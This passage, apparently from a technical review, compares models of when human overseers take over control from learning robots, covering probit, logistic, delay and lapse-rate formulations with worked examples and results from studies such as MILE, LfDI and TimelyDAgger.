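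Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to the assumption of independent errors in Boltzmann models of human behavior. They imagine a commuter who could take the shortest route, B, but has taken route A four days running. The standard model with known rewards treats those four days as unrelated errors and still predicts route B for the fifth. Real people are consistent, out of habit or because of a lasting bias. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, so that one choice is evidence about the next. In Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together, their model predicted people's actions far more accurately than the standard one did. They did not test it on takeovers, but the objection applies there too. An owner who grabbed the controls near the jar this morning will probably do so again this afternoon, and a model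 with independent errors can reflect that only by changing the margin.

### Choosing the moment to stop

Another way to avoid a new error at every step is to treat the entire run as one decision. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person sees the robot's planned path in advance and picks the moment t at which it should stop. Their formula is

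P(stop at t) = exp(β × r(run up to t)) / sum over all k of exp(β × r(run up to k))

where r is the total reward collected by that moment and β is the degree of rationality, the inverse of the noise parameter. Letting the robot finish is the last option on the list.

Here is a four-step run with invented rewards and β = 1:

| The robot stops | Total reward | exp(total) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
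| before step 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3% |
| after step 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 24% |
| after step 2 | 3 | 20.09 | 64% |
| after step 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| after step 4 (no takeover) | −4 | 0.02 | 0.06% |

The best moment to stop the robot is after step 2, when it has done something useful but hasn't yet done any harm. The probability of a stop is lower before and after that. The agent can learn something about every moment from a single stop, because the person chose that moment over all the others. But the model assumes that the person knows at the outset what the robot will do at step 4, which may be realistic for an arm that displays its planned path but is a strong assumption for a car in traffic.

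The model also counts similar options separately, a known flaw of Boltzmann models. McFadden illustrates this with a choice between a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people are evenly split, and then a second bicycle that differs only in colour becomes available. Half of them should still pick the pony, but the Boltzmann formula gives each of the three options a one-third chance because it doesn't account for the similarity between the bicycles.

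Neighbouring stopping times are like the two bicycles. Suppose the robot in the table pauses after step 1, so that ten moments in a row each have a total reward of 2. The sum of the exponentials rises from 31.2 to 97.7, and the probability of stopping at the best moment drops from 64% to 21%. The probability of stopping at some point during the pause is now 76%, even though the overseer's tastes and the quality of the robot's work haven't changed. An agent that relied on this formula could misread a takeover because one part of the run lasted longer.

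### Fitting the noise scale

When an agent already knows the margins, it can estimate the noise scale σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed record of takeovers most probable. In the jar scene the margins were +4, +1, −2 and −3, and the owner took over only at the last step. Under a probit model, the likelihood of that record is 0.019 with σ = 1, 0.122 with σ = 3 and 0.092 with σ = 10. With too little noise, the missing takeover at step 3 is nearly impossible, and with too much, the chance of takeover is close to one half at every step. Four steps are far too few for a serious estimate, but the procedure is the same with more data.

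Normally the agent doesn't know the margins. Ghosal and colleagues address this with a calibration phase. They tell the person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and fit β to that feedback before estimating unknown rewards. In simulated grid worlds, they used four calibration reward functions with five pieces of feedback for each. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better reward estimates than the common default of β = 1, and about as good as those from the true β.

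Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If the person's choice is worse than the best option by d under their true reward function, the likelihood of that function is at most exp(−βd). With d = 2, the bound is 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 5, so an agent that expects near-perfect choices can nearly rule out the true function after one mistake by the person. Expecting too much noise slows the agent's learning but doesn't make it rule out the true function so quickly.

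Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, in which fitting β helped with demonstrations that were hard to give and made little difference to easy comparisons. The participants gave no emergency stops, so the evidence for stops comes from simulation. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about what would happen next, and fitting β to their demonstrations brought no improvement. An overseer who is mistaken about what the robot is about to do has a similar bias.

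### MILE: the overseer's own plan

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the overseer's expectations a place in the formula. MILE, the method behind the glass-jar example, is the fullest probit model of takeovers in this literature. The decision depends on what the overseer would do, what they expect the robot to do next, and how much effort a takeover requires. If the overseer's intended action is a, the probability of a takeover is

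P(takeover given a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c)

Q(s, a) is the action value. The average is over the robot's possible actions a′, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each one is. Korkmaz and Bıyık call these beliefs the overseer's mental model of the robot. The constant c is the effort cost.

The margin is measured from the threshold Q(s, a) − c, which is the value of the overseer's own action minus the effort of taking it. Suppose the owner could move the arm to safety, with a value of 7 and an effort of c = 3, so the threshold is 4. If the owner is sure that the robot will swing at a glass jar, and that swing is worth 1, the margin is 1 − 4 = −3 and the takeover probability is 0.999. If the jar is plastic and the swing is worth 6, the margin is 6 − 4 = +2 and the probability is 0.023.

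This threshold falls when the overseer has no better action available. Once the jar can't be saved, the owner's best action may be worth no more than the robot's, and the model then predicts that the owner will probably not take over, even though things are going badly. EIL's fixed threshold would require a takeover in that case.

The overseer's intended action is uncertain as well. MILE treats the overseer as a noisy expert who picks actions by the Boltzmann formula:

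π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all a′ of exp(Q(s, a′))

The overall takeover probability is the average of the probit formula over these intended actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. Suppose the owner has two possible moves, worth 7 and 5, and thinks the robot is equally likely to hit the jar (worth 1) or miss it (worth 6), for an average value of 3.5. The Boltzmann formula gives the better move a probability of 0.88 and the worse one 0.12. The owner takes over with probability Φ(7 − 3.5 − 3) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69 when intending the better move, and Φ(5 − 3.5 − 3) = Φ(−1.5) = 0.07 when intending the worse one. The overall takeover probability is therefore 0.88 × 0.69 + 0.12 × 0.07, or about 0.62.

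### Log-probabilities in place of values

MILE never learns Q. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula and subtracting one action from another cancels the sum in the denominator:

ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

With values of 7 and 5, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119 to three decimal places. Their natural logarithms are −0.127 and −2.127, which differ by 2, the same as the gap between the values. The takeover formula contains only differences between values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can replace all of them with differences between log-probabilities. The robot then needs just two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the overseer's mental model.

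The substitution links how consistently an overseer acts to how much they care, though the two might be separate in a real person. If the overseer always makes nearly the same correction, the policy network gives every other action a very low probability, and the implied value gaps are enormous. Take a single control whose settings follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-probability of the average setting exceeds that of a setting one unit away by 1/(2 × 0.1²) = 50. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference is 200. Halving the spread of the overseer's corrections therefore quadruples the implied value gap, even if they care no more about the outcome.

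Because the log-probabilities vary so much between tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and the noise scale σ by hand for each task (*Supplementary Material*). The takeover formula becomes Φ((gap − c)/σ), where the gap is the value of the overseer's action minus the expected value of the robot's. The last column below, calculated from their settings, gives the takeover probability when the gap is zero and taking over would bring no benefit.

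| Task | c | σ | Takeover probability at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (simulated) | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pressing a button (simulated) | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer (simulated) | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Inserting a block (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 24% |

In the spacecraft task, c is a plausible measure of effort, because an overseer with nothing to gain almost never takes over. In the other four tasks, an overseer with nothing to gain would take over at between a fifth and a third of all steps, which is hard to believe of a real person. The stated purpose of the adjustment was to get smoother takeover probabilities. The values are therefore better read as numerical settings that keep training stable than as measurements of effort and noise. Someone using MILE on a new task would have to find new values.

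### Two losses

In the tasks with continuous controls, MILE trains its networks on two losses. The takeover loss is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to what happened) over all steps. If the model predicted a takeover with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the overseer takes over and 2.30 when they don't. The policy loss is −ln(the probability the policy gives to the overseer's action) and applies only to steps the overseer controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık weight the two equally. In the spacecraft task, where the robot has a short list of actions, a single loss covers both, with "no takeover" as an extra item on the list.

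The policy loss is an ordinary imitation loss. The takeover loss lets MILE learn from steps where the owner didn't take over. Suppose the model expected the owner to take over near the jar, and the owner sat still. Training can reduce the loss by changing the policy network so that the swing looks nearly as good as the owner's own move. It can also change the mental model so that it predicts the owner was expecting the robot to do something safer. Only the first change makes the robot more willing to swing at jars, and a single step without a takeover isn't enough to tell which change is right. In the real-robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık first train the mental model on the same three runs that they show to the person.

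Neither loss includes the action the robot actually took. This fits the assumption that the overseer decides before seeing that action, but it discards information. A swing that hit the jar and one that missed it count equally if the owner expected the same thing both times.

### Tests with simulated overseers

Korkmaz and Bıyık ran simulations on the first four tasks in the table. The robot began with a mediocre policy, and a separately trained expert policy played the overseer. For the overseer's mental model, they trained a network to imitate 100 runs of the robot's initial policy. They compared their method with others, including HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius. IWR and Sirius copy both the robot's own actions and the human's corrections, but give them different weights.

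After one round of training on a few runs (15 in the robot-arm tasks, 5 in the spacecraft task), MILE had the best success rate or score on every task, though it tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the spacecraft task and with RLIF on peg insertion. Korkmaz and Bıyık then trained for 20 rounds of one run each on the drawer and peg tasks. Within 10 rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the expert supervising it, and later exceeded it. On the drawer task, RLIF still did worse than MILE when given five full demonstrations. The imitation methods became competitive with enough demonstrations, but levelled off at around the expert's success rate. All these results are averages over three training runs per method, so small differences mean little.

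The simulated overseers used MILE's own probit model to decide when to take over, so MILE was fitting the formula that had generated its data. The competing methods either ignored the timing of takeovers or interpreted it differently. EIL had the same advantage in its driving simulations. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tuned c to keep takeovers below 30% of the steps, to match realistic conditions. (At the peg task's listed settings, an overseer with nothing to gain from taking over would do so more often than that, so the simulated overseer may not have used exactly those values.) The simulations are good evidence that the training method works when the model of the overseer is correct, but they can't show that the model is correct.

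### A real robot and ten people

In the real-robot test, a person supervised a WidowX arm that had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The fit was tight, so small corrections mattered. The robot's view came from a webcam, and the person could take over at any time with a game controller. The initial policy came from 120 human demonstrations and could not complete the task. Each training round added three supervised runs. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds (12 supervised runs), while the imitation methods struggled to improve on the initial policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık left out RLIF because it had done worse in simulation.

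This result avoids the simulations' circularity because a human decided when to take over. But it covers only one task, and the "handful" of takeovers came on top of 120 full demonstrations. The comparison also tests MILE as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the probit formula and how much from using the quiet steps at all.

Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested the takeover model more directly on the same block task, with ten participants aged 20 to 28. After practising with the controls and watching three runs of the initial policy, each participant supervised the robot in two sessions. One session had five runs followed by a single round of training, and the other had five rounds with two runs each. Nobody told the participants how often to intervene, and they were in control roughly 30–40% of the time.

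The study tested whether MILE could predict when participants would take over. MILE beat a rule that always predicts no takeover, which would be right on about 60–70% of steps given how often participants took over. It also beat a neural network trained on the earlier rounds to predict takeovers without any model of the overseer's reasoning. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

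These are fairly weak baselines. The network had only a few earlier rounds to learn from, and built-in structure helps a model most when data are scarce. The study didn't include a sharp-threshold or logistic version of the same model, so it supports modelling the overseer's decision but doesn't show that a normal error is better than any other. The probit and logistic curves are so close that data from ten people could hardly have distinguished them.

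Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two weaknesses in how MILE models the overseer. It assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, but three sample runs may not give them one. It also predicts takeovers from the current state, although a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The networks receive the previous three time steps as well as the current one, but that is a short history for modeling someone who is deciding whether to wait. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress has stalled for a while.

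## How does each model treat a takeover that comes late?

Suppose an overseer means to take over as soon as the margin reaches zero, but always reacts eight steps late. In one run the robot's behaviour gets worse slowly, and in another it gets worse three times as fast:

| | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the margin per step | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Margins of the eight steps before the takeover | 0, −0.1, … −0.7 | 0, −0.3, … −2.1 |
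| Margin at the takeover | −0.8 | −2.4 |

This overseer has a fixed standard and makes no random errors. Both kinds of model still lead the agent to misjudge the overseer, even if the agent knows every margin and only has to learn the threshold.

A sharp-threshold rule places the threshold between the last margin the overseer let pass and the margin at which they took over. That gives a value between −0.7 and −0.8 for the slow run and between −2.1 and −2.4 for the fast one. Both are too low, and no single threshold fits both runs. EIL's hinge losses allow a compromise threshold. If the agent labels only the takeover step as bad, the total loss is lowest, at 1.3, for any threshold between −2.1 and −1.8. The true threshold has a loss of 11.2, because the steps the overseer was slow to react to are all labeled good but fall on the wrong side of it. The agent would therefore treat a margin of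 −1.5 as acceptable.

A probit or logistic model applied step by step, such as the one Korkmaz and Bıyık use in MILE, treats the eight steps without a takeover as eight separate decisions to let the robot carry on. If each run starts ten steps before the margin reaches zero, the logistic model that makes the two runs most probable has a threshold of about −2.3 and a noise scale s of about 0.55. It gives the slow run's takeover a probability of only 6%.

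That noise comes entirely from mixing the two speeds. In either run alone, the takeover happens at the lowest margin in that run, so a sharp threshold fits perfectly and the fitted noise shrinks toward zero. When the agent pools the runs, it needs noise to explain why the overseer accepted a margin of −2.1 on one occasion and rejected −0.8 on another. The agent therefore infers a lenient, erratic overseer, although the real one is strict and consistent but slow.

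### Why noise can't stand in for delay

Because the errors in the probit and logistic models are symmetric, some takeovers should come early, at positive margins, but a delay never produces an early takeover. Giving the error a nonzero average would fix the direction, but the size of the correction depends on the speed. When the margin falls steadily,

margin at takeover = threshold − speed × delay

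so the correction would have to be 0.8 in the slow run and 2.4 in the fast one.

A delay also persists from one step to the next. A real distraction is a single event that covers all eight silent steps, but a model with a new error at every step can explain them only as eight separate mistakes in the same direction. In a probit model with the correct threshold and σ = 1, the probability of that many mistakes is about one in 3,800 in the slow run and one in 21 million in the fast run. Because the model can't represent a distraction as one event, fitting it lowers the estimated threshold instead.

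If the robot gets worse at two different speeds, the agent can use the formula above to separate delay from leniency. The equations −0.8 = threshold − 0.1 × delay and −2.4 = threshold − 0.3 × delay have only one solution, a threshold of 0 and a delay of 8. If the robot always got worse at a speed of 0.1, an overseer with a threshold of −0.8 and no delay would produce the same takeovers as this one. In practice the agent doesn't know the margins either, so it needs a further assumption or information about the delay.

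In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), delaying an expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds in simulated driving raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%, counting only collisions with the road user who had triggered the takeover. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement.

Late takeovers also make worse training data, because they show how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger, which copies only the corrections, to control a simulated humanoid. They used three equally large sets of expert data with different average delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

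### Labelling a window before the takeover

The simplest fix is to assume a fixed delay and label that many steps before each takeover as bad, as EIL does with its 15-step window. In the worked example, a window of eight steps is exactly right, because it labels all the silent steps at or below zero as bad. Both runs are then consistent with a threshold between 0 and 0.1. The difference in speed no longer matters, because the delay is the same number of steps in each run.

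Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), bases the window on reaction time. The human operator took about 2 seconds on average to respond, or roughly 15 robot actions, so Sirius gives the 15 steps before each takeover zero weight when it trains the policy to copy past behaviour. Treating those steps as ordinary robot behaviour led to worse policies in both simulated tasks. Each task had only one operator, so the right window for other people could be quite different.

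Sirius only ignores the steps in the window, while the method in *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the robot to avoid them. It labels the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and makes such actions less likely in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Across four simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%, while Sirius's weighting resulted in 39.5%. A standard preference-learning method that also took its labels from the timing of takeovers reached 43.5%, so part of the gain probably came from other features of the new method.

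A fixed window mislabels steps when the delay varies. If the overseer in the fast run had reacted after three steps, an eight-step window would have labelled five acceptable steps as bad, with margins as high as +1.5. If the overseer had taken 20 steps to react, it would have labelled the first 12 bad steps as good.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) argues that such a window also needs careful tuning, and proposes temporal-difference learning instead. This repeatedly moves the value of each step toward the value of the next, so a bad outcome also lowers the values of the steps that led to it. It removes the window, but late takeovers can still impair learning. Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF, which learns from its penalties in this way, succeeded less often when takeovers came late.

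### Finding where the trouble began

A more flexible window would start where the robot's behaviour went wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, look for that point with a method called PACT, which learns from 20 demonstrations of a task to estimate how much of it is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a run with a takeover, PACT searches the steps before the takeover for a drop in the estimate of more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect stretch begins there and ends when progress resumes or the human takes over.

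PACT then lowers the values of the steps in that stretch. The total size of the correction depends on how much the robot's value function overrated its own action compared with the human's at the takeover. Each step's share of it is

weight at step t = exp(−3 × (end − t)/(end − start))

The last step gets the full correction, the middle step gets 22% of it, and the first gets 5%. Liu and colleagues weighted the steps this way because it is less certain that the early ones caused the takeover.

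On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, the method it builds on. On a block-insertion task, removing both the search for the suspect stretch and the lowering of values reduced success after 30 minutes of training from 90% to 60%. Because the test removed both together, it doesn't show whether PACT's stretch is better than a fixed window. The search depends on a drop in progress, so a robot that merely stalls may not trigger it. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that such stalls are common before takeovers.

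### Spreading blame with a delay distribution

An older approach treats the delay as random. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied trainers who send a robot good or bad feedback instead of taking over, which raises the same timing problem. The simulated trainer's feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The agent wasn't given these probabilities, so it treated all three delays as equally likely and applied each piece of feedback to the recent steps that might have caused it.

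In a small maze, an agent that added the feedback to its current reward learned better than one without feedback when there was no delay. An average delay of 0.8 steps removed this advantage. DQN-TAMER, which combines the feedback with the maze's own rewards, still learned well even though the delay distribution it assumed was wrong.

The same idea can extend any of the takeover models. If p(d) is the probability of a delay of d steps, then

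P(takeover at step t) = sum over d of p(d) × P(overseer decides to take over at step t − d)

The probability of deciding can come from a sharp, probit or logistic model. With a sharp threshold at zero and a fixed delay of eight steps, this formula predicts both takeovers in the worked example with certainty. It places the uncertainty in the timing rather than in the overseer's standard. However, Arakawa and colleagues tested delays of at most two steps. A distracted person can take far longer, and a wide delay distribution attributes the takeover partly to many steps that had nothing to do with it.

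### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues designed a method specifically for late takeovers, called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). It assumes that the overseer reacts to accumulated cost. A takeover happens when

total cost of the last w steps > α

where w is the length of the window and α is the overseer's tolerance at the time. An attentive overseer has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a high α. A single serious error can exceed α immediately, while small errors have to add up.

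In the worked example, let the cost of a step be how far its margin is below zero, and let α = 3.5. The slow run's total cost passes α after eight steps, reaching 3.6 at a margin of −0.8. The fast run's total passes α after five steps, reaching 4.5 at a margin of −1.5. Faster deterioration therefore leads to a quicker takeover at a worse margin, which neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed delay would predict. If an overseer actually took eight steps to take over in the fast run, α would have to be at least 8.4. The tolerance α therefore has to vary between takeovers, and LfDI needs some information about it.

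LfDI uses that information to compare stretches of behaviour. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover, another did not, and the overseer was at least as tolerant during the first. The first stretch must have had a higher cost, because it exceeded the overseer's tolerance while the second stayed within a tolerance that was no higher. If the overseer was more tolerant during the second stretch, LfDI can't tell which had the higher cost, because a distracted overseer may have let something worse pass.

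The method learns the cost function from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. This is the two-option Boltzmann formula applied to the total costs of the two stretches, with the noise parameter set to 1. With totals of 3.6 and 2.8, the probability that the first stretch cost more is 0.69. LfDI combines a sharp rule for when takeovers happen with a noisy model for learning from them. Because it compares whole stretches, it doesn't have to treat each step without a takeover as approval.

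The comparisons alone didn't constrain the cost function enough, so Zhu and colleagues added a second loss. They changed an expert's action by a random amount and trained the cost function to output the size of that change. Without this loss, 99% of runs in their highway test ended in a crash or another driving failure.

### What the experts had to report

LfDI gets its information about tolerance by asking. After each takeover, the expert chooses one of four levels:

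1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate rescue.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert could no longer prevent the run from ending.

These levels describe how bad things had become, which is easier to judge than a delay measured in steps. Zhu and colleagues note that the expert could also answer after data collection ends.

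People supervised the robot in three traffic simulations: driving along a highway, crossing a roundabout and turning left at an intersection. The humanoid body is too hard for people to control, so a trained expert policy took over instead, according to a known cost function. In the table, "failed" means that the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway distance | Highway runs failed | Roundabout runs failed | Intersection runs failed | Humanoid reward |
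|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 3,863 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 36% | 45% | 3,344 |
| Preference learning | 513 | 83% | 32% | 46% | 3,739 |
| Noisy expert | 381 | 84% | 40% | 45% | 3,587 |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 30% | 44% | 2,433 |

The preference-learning baseline used direct judgements of which of two stretches was worse, and it had at least as many judgements as there were takeovers. The "noisy expert" baseline learned its cost function using only LfDI's second loss.

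All of EIL's cars failed on the highway, where they were the fastest of the five, as the worked example would suggest. Zhu and colleagues blame an overly optimistic cost function, which rated steps as good when the expert was merely slow to stop them. They had tried to adapt EIL's window, but labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did labelling every step outside the window as good. They finally labelled steps as good only if they were more than 30 steps before a takeover.

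LfDI's advantage was much smaller outside the highway test. At the intersection, it completed 51% of turns, compared with 52% for HG-DAgger, but had fewer failures. On the humanoid task, its lead over preference learning was well within one standard deviation. The highway test had the most takeovers, over 2,200, which favours a method that learns from their timing.

LfDI performed much worse without the experts' own reports. During data collection, Zhu and colleagues gave the expert a target level of tolerance, which they raised as the policy improved. When they trained LfDI on these targets instead of the expert's reports, the average highway distance fell from 928 to 706 and the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. That was still better than any other method, but the targets still provided a rough label for each takeover. The experiments didn't include a version with no information about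 lateness.

### Reading lateness from the correction

The overseer's first movements may show whether a takeover was late, without anyone having to ask the overseer. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system where the robot requests the takeover, so a late takeover means the robot asked too late. The robot measures how far its internal processing departs from what is normal in successful demonstrations, and asks for help when the departure exceeds a limit γ. The expert then finishes the task.

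After each takeover, TimelyDAgger examines the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, such as pulling back an arm that had been moving forward, the request probably came too late. If there was no such reversal and the robot would have done nearly the same as the expert, the request probably came too early. The system then updates its limit:

new γ = old γ × exp(−β × y)

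Here y is +1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 if the evidence is unclear. β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers the limit by about 10%, so the robot asks sooner next time.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether timing matters by having the expert take over at six fixed points in a simulated drawer task and training the robot on the same number of expert actions each time. The trained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert had taken over at step 80. An immediate takeover uses much of the expert's effort on things the robot can already do. The best moment for training can therefore be later than the moment a cautious overseer would choose.

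TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of simulated task and robot model. But an automatic expert stood in for the human, and the "human-gated" competitor took over by a preset rule triggered by failure, so its takeovers could be late by design. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real cable-insertion task, although Zhao and colleagues reported selected sequences of 30 trials for each method. In two simulated tasks, the robot learned more with an adaptive limit than with a fixed one, which is the most direct evidence that the reversal cue is useful.

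The same cue could replace some of the reports that LfDI requires from its experts, but neither group tested this. The cue would sometimes make a prompt takeover look late. If the robot's arm swings quickly toward the glass jar, even an owner who reacts promptly will pull the arm back.

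## How does each model treat missed and spurious takeovers?

The table gives each model's loss for two accidents in the jar scene. In the first, the owner's elbow knocks the joystick while the margin is +4. In the second, the owner has gone to answer the door and does nothing while the margin is −4. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. For the probability models, the loss is −ln(the probability of what happened).

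| Model | Takeover at m = +4 | No takeover at m = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule, as a probability model | infinite | infinite |
| Sharp rule, with hinge loss | 4 | 4 |
| Probit | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Logistic | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Probit with a 2% rate of spurious takeovers | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Probit with 2% rates of both errors | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The sharp rule's losses are infinite because it gives both events zero probability. The hinge loss is in units of value, so its 4 isn't directly comparable with the other numbers. Multiplying the logistic loss by s, which is 0.551 here, also gives 4.0, so the hinge and logistic models treat gross errors alike.

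The models' losses differ more as the error gets worse. For a takeover at m = +8, the hinge loss doubles to 8 and the logistic loss doubles to 14.5, while the probit loss more than triples, to 35. If the model includes a 2% rate of spurious takeovers, its loss stays at 3.9, because it already allows for takeovers that don't depend on the margin.

### What one slip does to a fit

Suppose an agent knows the action values and only has to estimate the overseer's threshold and noise. The overseer took over at 42 of 50 steps with a value of −1, at 8 of 50 steps with a value of +1, and at none of 50 steps with a value of +4. A probit overseer with a threshold of 0 and a noise scale of 1 would produce almost exactly this record. Now turn one of the last 50 steps into a spurious takeover and fit each model again by maximum likelihood:

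| Model | Noise (standard deviation) before the slip | Noise after | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Logistic | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Probit with a 2% spurious rate | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

A single slip in 150 steps raises the probit model's noise estimate by a third. The threshold estimate hardly changes, because the 100 steps near it constrain it. The extra noise also makes predictions less accurate at other values. At a value of +1, the model predicts takeovers at 25% of steps, although the overseer took over at 16%. If the engineer instead fixes the noise at 1, the slip raises the threshold by 0.09.

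The hinge loss has no noise scale that could increase to account for the slip. Before the slip, every threshold between −1 and +1 gives the same total loss of 16, so the other 149 steps don't determine which one to choose. The slip alone makes +1 the single best threshold. In EIL's racing test, the inconsistent expert similarly left the objective without a unique minimum.

A missed takeover lowers the threshold. If the last 50 steps had a value of −4 and the overseer failed to take over at one of them, the probit noise would again rise to 1.34, and the threshold would fall to −0.08. In practice the damage would probably be worse, because an overseer who has gone to answer the door misses every step until they return. Ten such steps in a row lower the probit model's log-likelihood by 104 nats.

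### Lapse rates

Perception researchers faced this problem long before roboticists did. In a typical experiment, a person tries many times to detect a signal at several strengths, and the researcher fits a curve of success rate against signal strength. The curve includes a lapse rate to account for mistakes people make even when the signal is obvious, because they sometimes blink or press the wrong button.

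Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, show that a single lapse can greatly change the slope of a fitted curve. Their hypothetical observer has answered 299 trials in six blocks, with no mistakes in the block with the strongest signal. On the 300th trial the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. If the researcher fixes the lapse rate at zero, the slope drops from 1.045 to 0.560, equivalent to nearly doubling the noise scale. If the researcher estimates the lapse rate from the data instead, the estimate is 1.4% and the slope is 1.062.

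They then simulated thousands of experiments with true lapse rates of up to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the fitted slope as much as 30% too shallow. The error stayed about the same size from 120 trials to 960, while the estimates became more precise, so the true slope often fell outside the 95% confidence interval. The error was largest when the experiment included trials at stimulus strengths where the observer should almost always have been right. This is a problem for modeling takeovers of a competent robot, because at most of its steps the overseer should almost never take over.

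Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the fit choose a lapse rate between 0 and 6%, but how well this works is disputed. According to the abstract of his 2012 article, Nicolaas Prins confirmed that assuming no lapses causes error, but found that freeing the lapse rate in this way left a systematic error in both threshold and slope.

### The four-parameter takeover curve

Adding lapses at both ends turns the probit model into

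P(takeover) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × Φ(−m/σ)

The four parameters are the threshold (inside m), the noise scale σ, the rate of spurious takeovers γ and the rate of missed takeovers λ. The probability of a takeover levels off at γ instead of zero when the robot's behaviour is excellent, and at 1 − λ when it is terrible. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* fits a curve of this form to a detection task that resembles supervision, in which listeners released a bar to report what they had heard. In that task, γ is the rate of random releases and λ is the rate of misses.

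Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, point out that such a curve is equivalent to a mixture of two processes. With probability γ + λ, the overseer ignores the margin and takes over in a fixed share of those cases. Otherwise, the overseer follows the ordinary probit model. The agent can therefore calculate the probability that a given takeover was a slip. With γ and λ both at 2% and σ = 1, that probability is 12% at m = +1, 48% at m = +2 and 99.8% at m = +4.

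This calculation depends on the agent's own estimate of the margin, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that an action has a margin of +4 rather than −1, and the overseer takes over. Under the plain probit model, a takeover is about 27,000 times as likely if the margin is −1, so the agent now thinks −1 is more likely. With the two lapse rates, a takeover is only 41 times as likely, so the agent still favors +4. A second takeover would make it slightly favor −1, since 41 × 41 is about 1,700. A lapse rate therefore protects the agent from being misled by accidental takeovers, but also makes it slower to accept a sincere correction.

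A takeover at a safe-looking action isn't necessarily a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the curve has levelled off, because mistakes on an experiment's easiest trials can also come from poor perception. An overseer with a bad view of the arm might misjudge a margin of +4 and take over.

### Where the rates could come from

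Some researchers assume a lapse rate. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* uses 2% for yes-or-no tasks and splits the lapses equally between the two answers. In a takeover model, that would mean spurious and missed takeover rates of 1% each.

Estimating the rates requires data from the flat ends of the curve. According to the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, leaving the lapse rate free causes problems when there are few or no trials there. A supervised robot produces long stretches of safe behaviour, so the rate of spurious takeovers should be fairly easy to estimate. Terrible actions are rare, and a good overseer cuts them short, so the estimated rate of missed takeovers will often be little more than a guess.

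One remedy is the catch trial, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes as a trial so easy that any error must come from inattention. A robot could mix in recordings of obvious failures and check whether the overseer reacts. Staging real failures would also measure the rate of missed takeovers, but it would break some jars.

### A threshold with constant error rates

If the noise scale shrinks to zero and the two lapse rates remain, the four-parameter curve becomes a step, with takeover probability 1 − λ at every negative margin and γ at every positive one. This third option, between the sharp rule and the smooth curves, keeps a definite threshold but never gives an event zero probability.

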